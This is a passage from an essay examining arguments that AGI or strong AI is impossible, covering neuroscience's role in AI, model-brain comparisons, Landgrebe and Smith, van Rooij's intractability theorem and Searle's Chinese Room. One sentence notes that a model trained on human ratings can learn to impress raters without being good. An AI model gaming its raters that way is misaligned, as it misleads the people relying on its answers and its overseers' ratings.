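The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days that human ingenuity was still involved. His example was networks for recognising images, which work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Roitblat makes the same objection at greater length, in 17 items. Some built-in knowledge is therefore useful, but in Brooks's example it is a fact about pictures, not a theory of how people see.

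Sutton doesn't think that language models prove his point. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written rather than from the results of their own actions, and he doubted that they would lead to the kind of intelligence he wants. He thinks they lack a way to learn continually from experience, which is very close to the requirement of Voss and Jovanović. He regards this as a problem for people who design learning algorithms, and doesn't think they need to wait for an explanation of the brain.

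### What brain research gave to AI

Neuroscience did contribute to AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold, and they showed that networks of these neurons could carry out logical operations. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was a network of this type that learned by adjusting its connections.

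Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a program in 1980, with alternating layers modeled on the two cell types. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. Later versions of these networks, known as convolutional networks, became the dominant method of image recognition after 2012.

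Reinforcement learning owes a lot to the psychology of animal learning, and later it paid the debt back. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto developed algorithms that learn from the difference between what the learner expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. They fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly, don't react when it arrives as predicted, and fire less when predicted juice fails to come. So a formula from computer science helped to explain a brain, which is the reverse of the order premise 3 assumes.

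AI took a handful of rough ideas from the brain, most of them decades old, and developers have since added much that does not come from it. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to learn by backpropagation, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI will need neuroscience again, especially for the physical skills that even a mouse has. They may be right that it would help, but their case is that brain research speeds up AI, while premise 3 requires that strong AI or AGI can't be built without it.

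### Do language models work like brains?

Training may have led language models to the same procedures that brains use. If so, a theory of the brain might come from AI rather than having to precede it. Researchers test this by having people read sentences in a brain scanner and giving the same sentences to a model. They then look for a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test it on sentences not used to find it.

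Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way in 2021. In some of the data, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to match the brain better. The following year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported on nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The electrodes picked up signals related to the next word before the patients heard it, which suggests that brains also predict the next word.

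In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data used by Schrimpf and colleagues, and much of the match between language models and brain activity disappeared. Brain activity changes slowly, so two measurements taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. The earlier method had split neighbouring measurements between the training and test sets. With that split, a trivial model that used only which measurements were close in time scored higher than the language models. When the researchers separated the two sets properly, sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and the meanings of single words accounted for most of the remaining match on the main dataset. A small remainder seemed to reflect the way words combine.

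Comparisons of behaviour have had a similar history. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models did in nearly every experiment. Critics led by Jeffrey Bowers replied that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. A model can evidently predict people's choices without sharing their limits, and so probably without working as they do.

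Language models become less like people in one respect as they improve. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that larger models are worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read each word, partly because large models predict rare names better than people do. Models also train on far more language than people hear. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model underneath Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. Language models and brains have some things in common, but the models became useful without having to rediscover how brains learn.

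### The knowledge that builders still need

Premise 3 is probably false if it means that nobody can build a general intelligence without first understanding how brains and minds work. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and the developers of today's AI systems don't know how brains and minds work either. The premise still holds for people who want to copy a brain, because they have to know which of its details matter.

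Training does require a way to tell better performance from worse. Developers have one for mathematics, programming and games, where AI systems have improved most. For work whose quality is a matter of opinion, or becomes clear only after years, they often ask people to rate the model's answers. This works up to a point, but a model can learn to produce answers that impress raters without being good. If missing knowledge is blocking AGI, the best candidate is knowledge of how to judge and reward such work, perhaps together with a way for systems to keep learning after training ends.

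Neither a theory of good judgement nor a method of continual learning has to come from neuroscience. People who study law or management may know more about what makes a judgement good than people who study the prefrontal cortex, and engineers may find, by trial and error, a learning method that works. A complete theory of good judgement may not be necessary. Schools and employers teach good judgement without one, mostly by giving people examples and correcting their mistakes.

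## Can it be proved that AGI is out of a computer's reach?

Some authors claim to have proved that AGI is impossible, or that building it would take an astronomical amount of time. This is a much stronger claim than the missing-knowledge argument, which leaves open that builders might acquire the missing knowledge next year. A proof of impossibility would rule out AGI however much people learned about the brain.

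Computer science does contain proofs that some tasks are out of a computer's reach. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong, so no perfect predictor can exist.

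Turing's proof works because stopping has an exact meaning and the argument covers every possible program. In Brain Inspired's *BI 240 Cristopher Moore* (2026), a podcast interview, the complexity theorist Cristopher Moore explains why results like this are hard to get. One good method shows that a problem is no harder than a certain level, but proving that it is at least that hard requires ruling out clever methods nobody has thought of yet. A proof that AGI is out of a computer's reach would have to rule out every way of building one, and it would need an exact statement of what an AGI does. It would also have to identify a relevant difference between computers and brains, because people have general intelligence. Turing's proof didn't need such a difference, since people can't predict what every program will do either.

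### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to find this difference is in mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms and rules is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could be applied by a machine, then some true statement about numbers cannot be proved from it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, used this theorem to argue that mathematicians are not machines.

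Suppose a program F prints every theorem that human mathematicians could ever prove. Gödel's method produces a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when F never prints it. If F prints only truths, it never prints G, because printing G would make G false, and therefore G is true. A mathematician who follows this reasoning has established G, so F does not print everything that mathematicians can prove.

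The standard reply is that the mathematician has established G only if F prints nothing false. F would be an enormously complicated program, and real mathematicians make mistakes, so nobody could tell by inspecting F that it had no errors. The mathematician can still prove that G is true if F is consistent, but F can prove that too. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) names Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who objected to assuming that human reasoning is infallible. An AGI would not have to be infallible either, since it only has to match people.

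### Models that nobody can obtain

Penrose needs brains to do something that no computer could do even in principle. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make no such claim. They are strict materialists, and they don't think the obstacle is slow hardware. They think that nobody can ever obtain the mathematical models that an AGI would need. They took this position in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and at book length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer objections. It runs roughly as follows:

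1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. To reproduce a system's behaviour on a computer, someone needs an adequate model of the system, whether people write it or training finds it.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment.
3. Complex systems produce non-ergodic processes, in which the past is an unreliable guide to the future.
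4. Mathematics can model such processes only partly, approximately and for limited purposes. Machine learning doesn't get round this, because it relies on future data being like the training data.
5. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Energy keeps flowing through a complex system, so it never settles into equilibrium. Its parts depend on one another, several forces act at once, and the effect of an event depends on the context. The system also evolves, so even the range of states it can be in changes. A jet engine, by contrast, is complicated but not complex, and engineers can write down equations for most of what it does.

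One of Landgrebe and Smith's early examples was conversation, in which each remark changes the context and what the speakers want. They argued that AI models cannot emulate this. A 2025 experiment weakens the example. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people took it for the human 73% of the time. The conversations were short, but they could be about anything.

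### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. If one person rolls a fair die a million times, the average will be very close to 3.5, and so will the average if a million people each roll once. To write this down for a system that changes in steps, let x be its starting state, T the rule that moves it on by one step, and f some quantity that can be measured in each state. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for an ergodic system

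lim (n → ∞) (1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] = E[f]

The left side is the average of f over time along one path, and E[f] is its average over all states, weighted by their probability. The equation holds for almost every starting point. An ergodic system's states can't be divided into separate regions that the system never leaves and that each have a nonzero probability of containing the starting point.

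Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The mean factor is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so across many players the average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who goes on playing will win about half the rounds, and each pair of one win and one loss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore

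√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If a large crowd of players each start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their expected average is about £13,150, but the player in the middle of the crowd has 52p. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all the money, and only about 14% finish with more than they started with. An investor who was shown the average and took it for their own prospects would almost certainly be ruined.

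Machine learning also relies on an average. During training, an algorithm reduces a model's mean error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Developers want the error to be low on later examples too, but statistical theory guarantees this only if those examples come from the same distribution as the training data. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. For instance, a model trained to recognise pedestrians in summer may do badly in winter, when people wear thick coats. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, that the data in use will therefore always differ from the training data, and that good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

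### Is a non-ergodic process unlearnable?

The gamble is non-ergodic but very easy to learn. Anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out both factors and their odds, and from these how a typical player would fare. They could also measure the logarithm of the factor, which, unlike wealth, is ergodic because its average over time is the same as its average across players.

A simpler case is a bag of trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Across all the coins, heads come up half the time, but any one coin gives either all heads or all tails, so the process is non-ergodic. After one toss, an observer can predict every later one.

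Landgrebe and Smith accept that simple examples like the gamble contain regularities, and deny that this carries over to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity isn't what prevents learning. They must also show that human behaviour and its surroundings have too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of ergodicity. Some patterns obviously do recur, since people follow grammar, queue in shops and move chess pieces according to the rules.

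The atmosphere is also a complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. In 2023 Rémi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather data. Its forecasts for up to ten days ahead were more accurate than those of the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, so GraphCast is a partial model, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but it is still good enough to be useful.

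They are right that distribution shift removes the usual guarantee. But a system can succeed without a guarantee, and some guarantees need no fixed distribution at all. Suppose a learner has to make a yes-or-no prediction in each of T rounds, with advice from N advisers. The learner gives each adviser a weight, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, follows that adviser, and afterwards reduces the weight of everyone who was wrong. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that, with a suitable reduction, the learner can expect to make at most

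√(T × ln N / 2)

more mistakes than the best adviser. With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, that is about 152 extra mistakes. This holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the method but can't foresee the random picks. It doesn't help a learner whose advisers are all bad, so it falls a long way short of a recipe for AGI. But it does show that a changing world doesn't make learning mathematically impossible.

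Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with new and constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because the small network that learned to add on a clock correctly answered sums that weren't in its training data. A more reasonable reading is that machines can't cope with situations of a new kind. The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against that claim, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra was trained on.

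They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* in support of the prediction. In this 2025 study, reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once there were enough discs. But the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and it stays the same as discs are added. Only the answer gets longer, at 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or 1,023 for 10. The failures are therefore poor evidence about how models handle novelty. Critics also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

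### Can a network represent and learn what a brain does?

Defenders of AGI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Suppose that f is a continuous function whose inputs stay within fixed bounds. However small a margin ε one chooses, there is a neural network g with a single hidden layer such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every allowed input x

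provided the network has enough units and they respond to their inputs in a suitable way (later work showed that nearly any response will do except a polynomial). If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, it seems to follow that some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and gives no reason to think that training on limited data will find it. This is correct, so AGI does not follow from the theorem. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas living things face open and shifting domains, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. These points are less convincing. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but the input can include what happened in between. A language model's input already includes the earlier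 conversation for this reason.

A deeper objection, from physics, is David Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible because a brain is a physical object too. It rests on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which he proposed in 1985, that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

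Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and say that modern physics doesn't support it. They also argue that it is no use without the facts about a particular brain. In quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies in the system and ħ is a constant. Someone who wanted to apply this to a brain would need H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. Nobody can measure all that. Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not be able to predict an open environment.

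The point about measurement is strong against a particle-by-particle copy. Whole brain emulation is more modest and would leave out most of this detail, if its builders can find out which details matter. The point about prediction fails because the original brain can't predict an open environment either, yet it is intelligent. An exact simulation of a competent accountant, connected to a screen and a keyboard, could do accounts without being able to forecast the economy.

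### Must anyone model a whole brain?

The argument also depends on how good a model has to be. At one point Landgrebe and Smith describe all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems whose behaviour mathematical models can't capture. Engineers nevertheless design bridges and autopilots with mathematical models, because a model can be adequate for a purpose without capturing everything. Landgrebe and Smith accept this for limited purposes, but say intelligence is different because it requires the whole system to function. They note that drugs which disturb only part of the brain's chemistry can badly disrupt thinking. This shows that a brain needs its own parts in working order. Many individual transistors were just as essential to the games on Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, but the same games can run on chips with a very different design.

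The computer scientist William Rapaport made a similar objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). In his view, the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, and does not prove that there can be no others. He adds that perfect models may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. The 2026 paper nearly concedes the first point, since it says that being able to simulate a brain in principle is compatible with being unable to obtain the models in practice. It then doubts that the human mind can create the mathematics required. This may be true, but it is a prediction about what mathematicians can achieve and does not prove that AGI is impossible.

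Human intelligence also poses a problem for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which is what they call intelligence. But brains have no complete mathematical model of the world, and like machines, they learn from a limited past. If they can still respond adequately, then doing so doesn't require a complete model. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a brain is itself a complex system and doesn't work by running a model. But they would then have to show that no algorithm could respond to new situations about as well as a brain does, and the lack of an exact model of the brain doesn't show that.

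"Without any preparation" also overstates what people can do. Someone driving in snow for the first time has years of experience with slippery floors, and may still slide off the road. A sensible driver slows down, tries the brakes on an empty stretch of road and asks someone local for advice. People cope with change by applying rules that still hold, testing their surroundings and continuing to learn. Machines can do all these things to some extent. Their greatest weakness is probably the lack of continual learning, which Sutton and others have pointed out. Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of current systems is a good one here, though engineers are already working on the problem.

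The new edition of their book adds an argument that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. But a skill that a person can't describe still shows in their movements, which cameras and sensors can record.

Much of their paper concerns flawed benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using after an audit. To their credit, they write that it would be a mistake to think these flaws vindicate their claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A flawed test can't establish that a model has an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent. They also grant that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

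### The theorem about Dr Ingenia

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something closer to a proof in the mathematician's sense. They are cognitive scientists and computer scientists who accept that human thinking is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. A program that behaves like a person therefore exists in principle. They claim to have proved that finding it by machine learning is intractable.

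A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If every method needs something like 2ⁿ steps, faster computers hardly help. In Moore's example, doubling the speed of a computer that can handle inputs of size 100 only lets it handle inputs of size 101.

The best-known class of apparently intractable problems contains those whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find, such as sudoku (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Computer scientists call the easily solved problems P and the easily checked ones NP. Most believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way of solving it would give a fast way of solving every problem in NP.

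The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier than a real engineer's in several ways:

- She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each one pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and none contains errors.
- She can use any method of machine learning, including those nobody has invented yet.
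- There is certain to be a suitable program that is small enough for her computer's memory.
- She only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible, and the program she finds only has to do slightly better than chance.

To state the last condition exactly, let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that people might show in situation s. A program A is good enough if, for situations drawn from D,

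Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of the situation, and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 of them, guessing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to do only a little better than that.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each consist of a string of n zeros and ones and a label, which is also 0 or 1. They also receive a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts the label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They have to say which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is NP-hard. van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

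1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for solving her problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to her method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that the method produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
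5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look impressive but will be wrong in an enormous number of situations. They extend this to single human capacities such as language and reasoning. They also extend it to building a mind one piece at a time, because putting the pieces together quickly would also solve the intractable problem.

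### Human data are not arbitrary data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a flaw in the second step. Dr Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that the method will also work on strings and labels that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. The letter D stands for human behaviour in the description of the problem, but for almost any distribution in the proof. A child can learn any human language from examples, but no child could learn to predict the output of an arbitrary cipher. A proof that learning arbitrary ciphers is intractable would not show that children can't learn to talk.

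If Dr Ingenia's method must work on every distribution, the proof holds. But then it shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The proof's one restriction on the distribution D is that an efficient program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows many distributions that no human population would produce, such as those made up of strings that break every rule of grammar.

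He also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would "prove" that nobody can train a network to label the photographs. Networks have done this well since 2012. The same proof would even apply to deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey, which takes a few lines of code.

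The underlying mistake is to infer that because a general problem is provably hard, a particular case of it must be hard too. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses a parallel in mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard in general, yet programs have found some proofs that people wanted. In 1996, for example, a theorem prover written by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s.

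Any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make real learning methods suit some kinds of data better than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had the bias Brooks described, that a cat is still a cat when it moves. No bias helps with every possible distribution, but a proof about AGI has to show that none would help with human behaviour. It would also need an exact mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. Moore doubts that the brain as a whole is even solving well-defined problems in the computer scientist's sense.

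Someone might try to repair the proof by finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour. For example, people can encrypt a message with pencil and paper, using a secret random key as long as the message, and nobody can predict the result without the key. But a machine's failure to predict it would not show that the machine lacked intelligence, since other people can't predict it either. Guerzhoy argues that such a repair must also show that the unlearnable part is interesting in itself. He does not claim to have proved the opposite of the theorem, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

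Van Rooij and colleagues also say that current AI fails to meet the very low standard in their theorem, which is only to beat chance. This is hard to square with how language models perform. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, but a language model usually answers an ordinary question with something a person might have written, which is far better than chance. The standard averages over the situations people actually meet, so success in common situations counts towards it. Either human behaviour is not one of the hard cases, at least at the sizes people have tried, or beating chance is a poor measure of being human-like.

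Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered it in print. In the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) groups their argument with many others that concern what a machine can learn from a feasible amount of data, rather than what it could compute or represent. He finds that no one has proved any of these arguments for human-level language, partly because cognitive science is not yet exact enough to state them.

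He also objects, more speculatively, that assuming P ≠ NP may beg the question in this debate. The Earth is a physical system that produced people who can talk. If producing them was an intractable problem, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, as Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect would allow.

This is too hasty, for a reason close to his own objection to the theorem. Intractability describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and it sets no minimum for a case of fixed size. Evolution may have solved one manageable case of a problem that is intractable in general. Dr Ingenia's problem may also have manageable cases, since the theorem doesn't establish how large a situation has to be before learning becomes infeasible. Evolution was also solving a different problem from hers, because it had no examples of human behaviour to learn from.

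## Does the argument hold for machines with conscious minds?

Dr Ingenia would have succeeded if her program behaved like a person, whether or not it understood or felt anything. Strong AI in Searle's sense is the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind, so the question is whether the program understands or feels anything. The missing-knowledge argument looks more promising here than it did for AGI. Engineers can often build an ability without a theory of it because they can test whether a machine has it, but nobody knows how to test whether a machine is conscious.

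### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no. The story doesn't mention this, but the designers had given the program general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle imagined doing its work himself:

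1. He sits in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters to other characters by their shapes alone.
3. He follows the rules and passes back the characters they specify.
4. Unknown to him, the three batches are background information, a story and questions about the story. What he passes back are the answers, and the rules are the program.
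5. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), John Searle made the argument as a short deduction. Programs are purely formal, in that they manipulate symbols without reference to what the symbols mean. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things, such as an election. Manipulating symbols is not enough to give them meaning. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

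The third step is the disputed one, and the Chinese Room is supposed to make it obvious. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered in the same issue of *Scientific American* with an analogy. Suppose that someone in the 1860s tries to refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet in a dark room. He sees no light and declares the theory false. But the magnet does produce waves, and their frequency is far too low for him to see them. Understanding might likewise be present in the Chinese Room without being obvious to the man inside. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, whereas symbols have no physical effects of their own. But a running program is a physical process whose effects depend on how the program is organised. The two sides disagree about whether such effects can amount to understanding,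 so the third step assumes much of what Searle wants to prove.

Searle thought his Chinese room argument also covered neural networks, which would include today's language models. He noted that one unit can compute step by step anything that many units can compute at once. He also replaced the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn it.

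### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Defenders of strong AI often answer that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers this systems reply by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone says that part of him does, Searle points out that the English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which.

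Searle's inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't is weaker than he thinks. A computer can run a program that imitates a different kind of computer, and the imitation may open files that its host can't. A man might similarly contain a system that understood something he didn't. Scale also matters. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation a second without rest, the man would take over 4,400 years per token, and nobody has reliable intuitions about what a process like that could understand. Still, the systems reply doesn't show that the system understands anything. As Searle complains, the only evidence that it does is that it gives the right answers.

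The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to the world. Searle observes that people who make this reply concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Developers have since connected language models to cameras and robots, and his answer would be the same, because the pictures reach the model as numbers.

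According to the brain simulator reply, a program that reproduced every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. Searle found this an odd defence, because the attraction of strong AI was that it would explain the mind without neuroscience. If researchers had to know how the brain worked first, he wrote, "we wouldn't bother with AI". Premise 3 of the missing-knowledge argument is therefore close to the opposite of strong AI. Searle then imagined a man operating a huge set of water pipes with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out whatever about neurons produces a mind, just as a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza.

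Nobody has shown whether consciousness is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really performs, or digestion, which a simulated stomach does not. So even a perfect whole brain emulation, which would settle whether a machine can have human mental abilities, would leave open whether the machine is conscious.

### Searle's argument and the argument from ignorance

Searle thought that machines can obviously think, because people are machines and people think. He also thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one would have a mind, and he regarded it as "up for grabs" whether something made of other materials could. He compared this to replacing a car's petrol engine with an electric one, which can work by a different mechanism but must produce at least as much power to drive the car as fast. In his view, an artificial mind would similarly need causal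 powers equivalent to the brain's, and running a program would not supply them.

A conscious machine would not prove strong AI. It might be conscious because of what its chips do physically, in which case a different computer could run the same program without being conscious.

Someone can accept either Searle's argument or the missing-knowledge argument and reject the other. Searle's argument concerns what programs can do in principle, so if it is sound, it will still be sound when neuroscientists have explained everything about the brain. A discovery next year could refute the missing-knowledge argument, because it concerns what people know now.

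But Searle's positive view partly supports the missing-knowledge argument. He wrote that science was "largely ignorant of how brains function to produce mental states". If a machine needs the brain's causal powers to have a mind, and nobody knows which powers those are, then nobody can confidently set out to build one.

Somebody could still build a conscious machine by accident. Evolution produced conscious animals, as it produced intelligent ones, through a process that involved no understanding, and an engineer might do the same while trying to build something useful. But without knowing more about consciousness, the engineer couldn't tell that it had happened.

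### Why behaviour is weaker evidence here

If a system solves a thousand new mathematics problems, it can solve problems of that kind, however it works inside. But behaviour that looks conscious is only evidence of consciousness. Searle's critics pointed out that people rely on such evidence all the time, since nobody has direct access to anyone else's mind. With people and animals, though, we can also consider how similar their bodies are to ours, and with a computer we have only its behaviour. Searle notes that we credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

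What language models say is unreliable evidence of consciousness. They learn from a huge amount of text in which people describe pain, boredom and delight, so they would produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not they had any. Their denials of having feelings are no more informative, because developers also train them in how to talk about themselves.

A person can also be conscious without showing it in their behaviour. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman who had been unresponsive since a car accident and whose doctors thought she was unaware of her surroundings. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity looked the same as that of healthy volunteers. This was persuasive because she had a human brain, and the researchers knew how imagining tennis affects human brain activity. Researchers have no group of machines known to be conscious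 with which to make a similar comparison.

Researchers would need a theory of which features of a brain make it conscious, so that they could check whether a machine has those features. They would also have to specify what they mean by consciousness. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious if a system can freely use it to reason, act and report. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for whoever has it, such as the way a toothache feels. The two usually go together in people, and some philosophers and scientists think they are the same thing.

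### Two theories and their joint test

A 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count exceeded 200, according to PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Two of the most studied theories have very different implications for computers.

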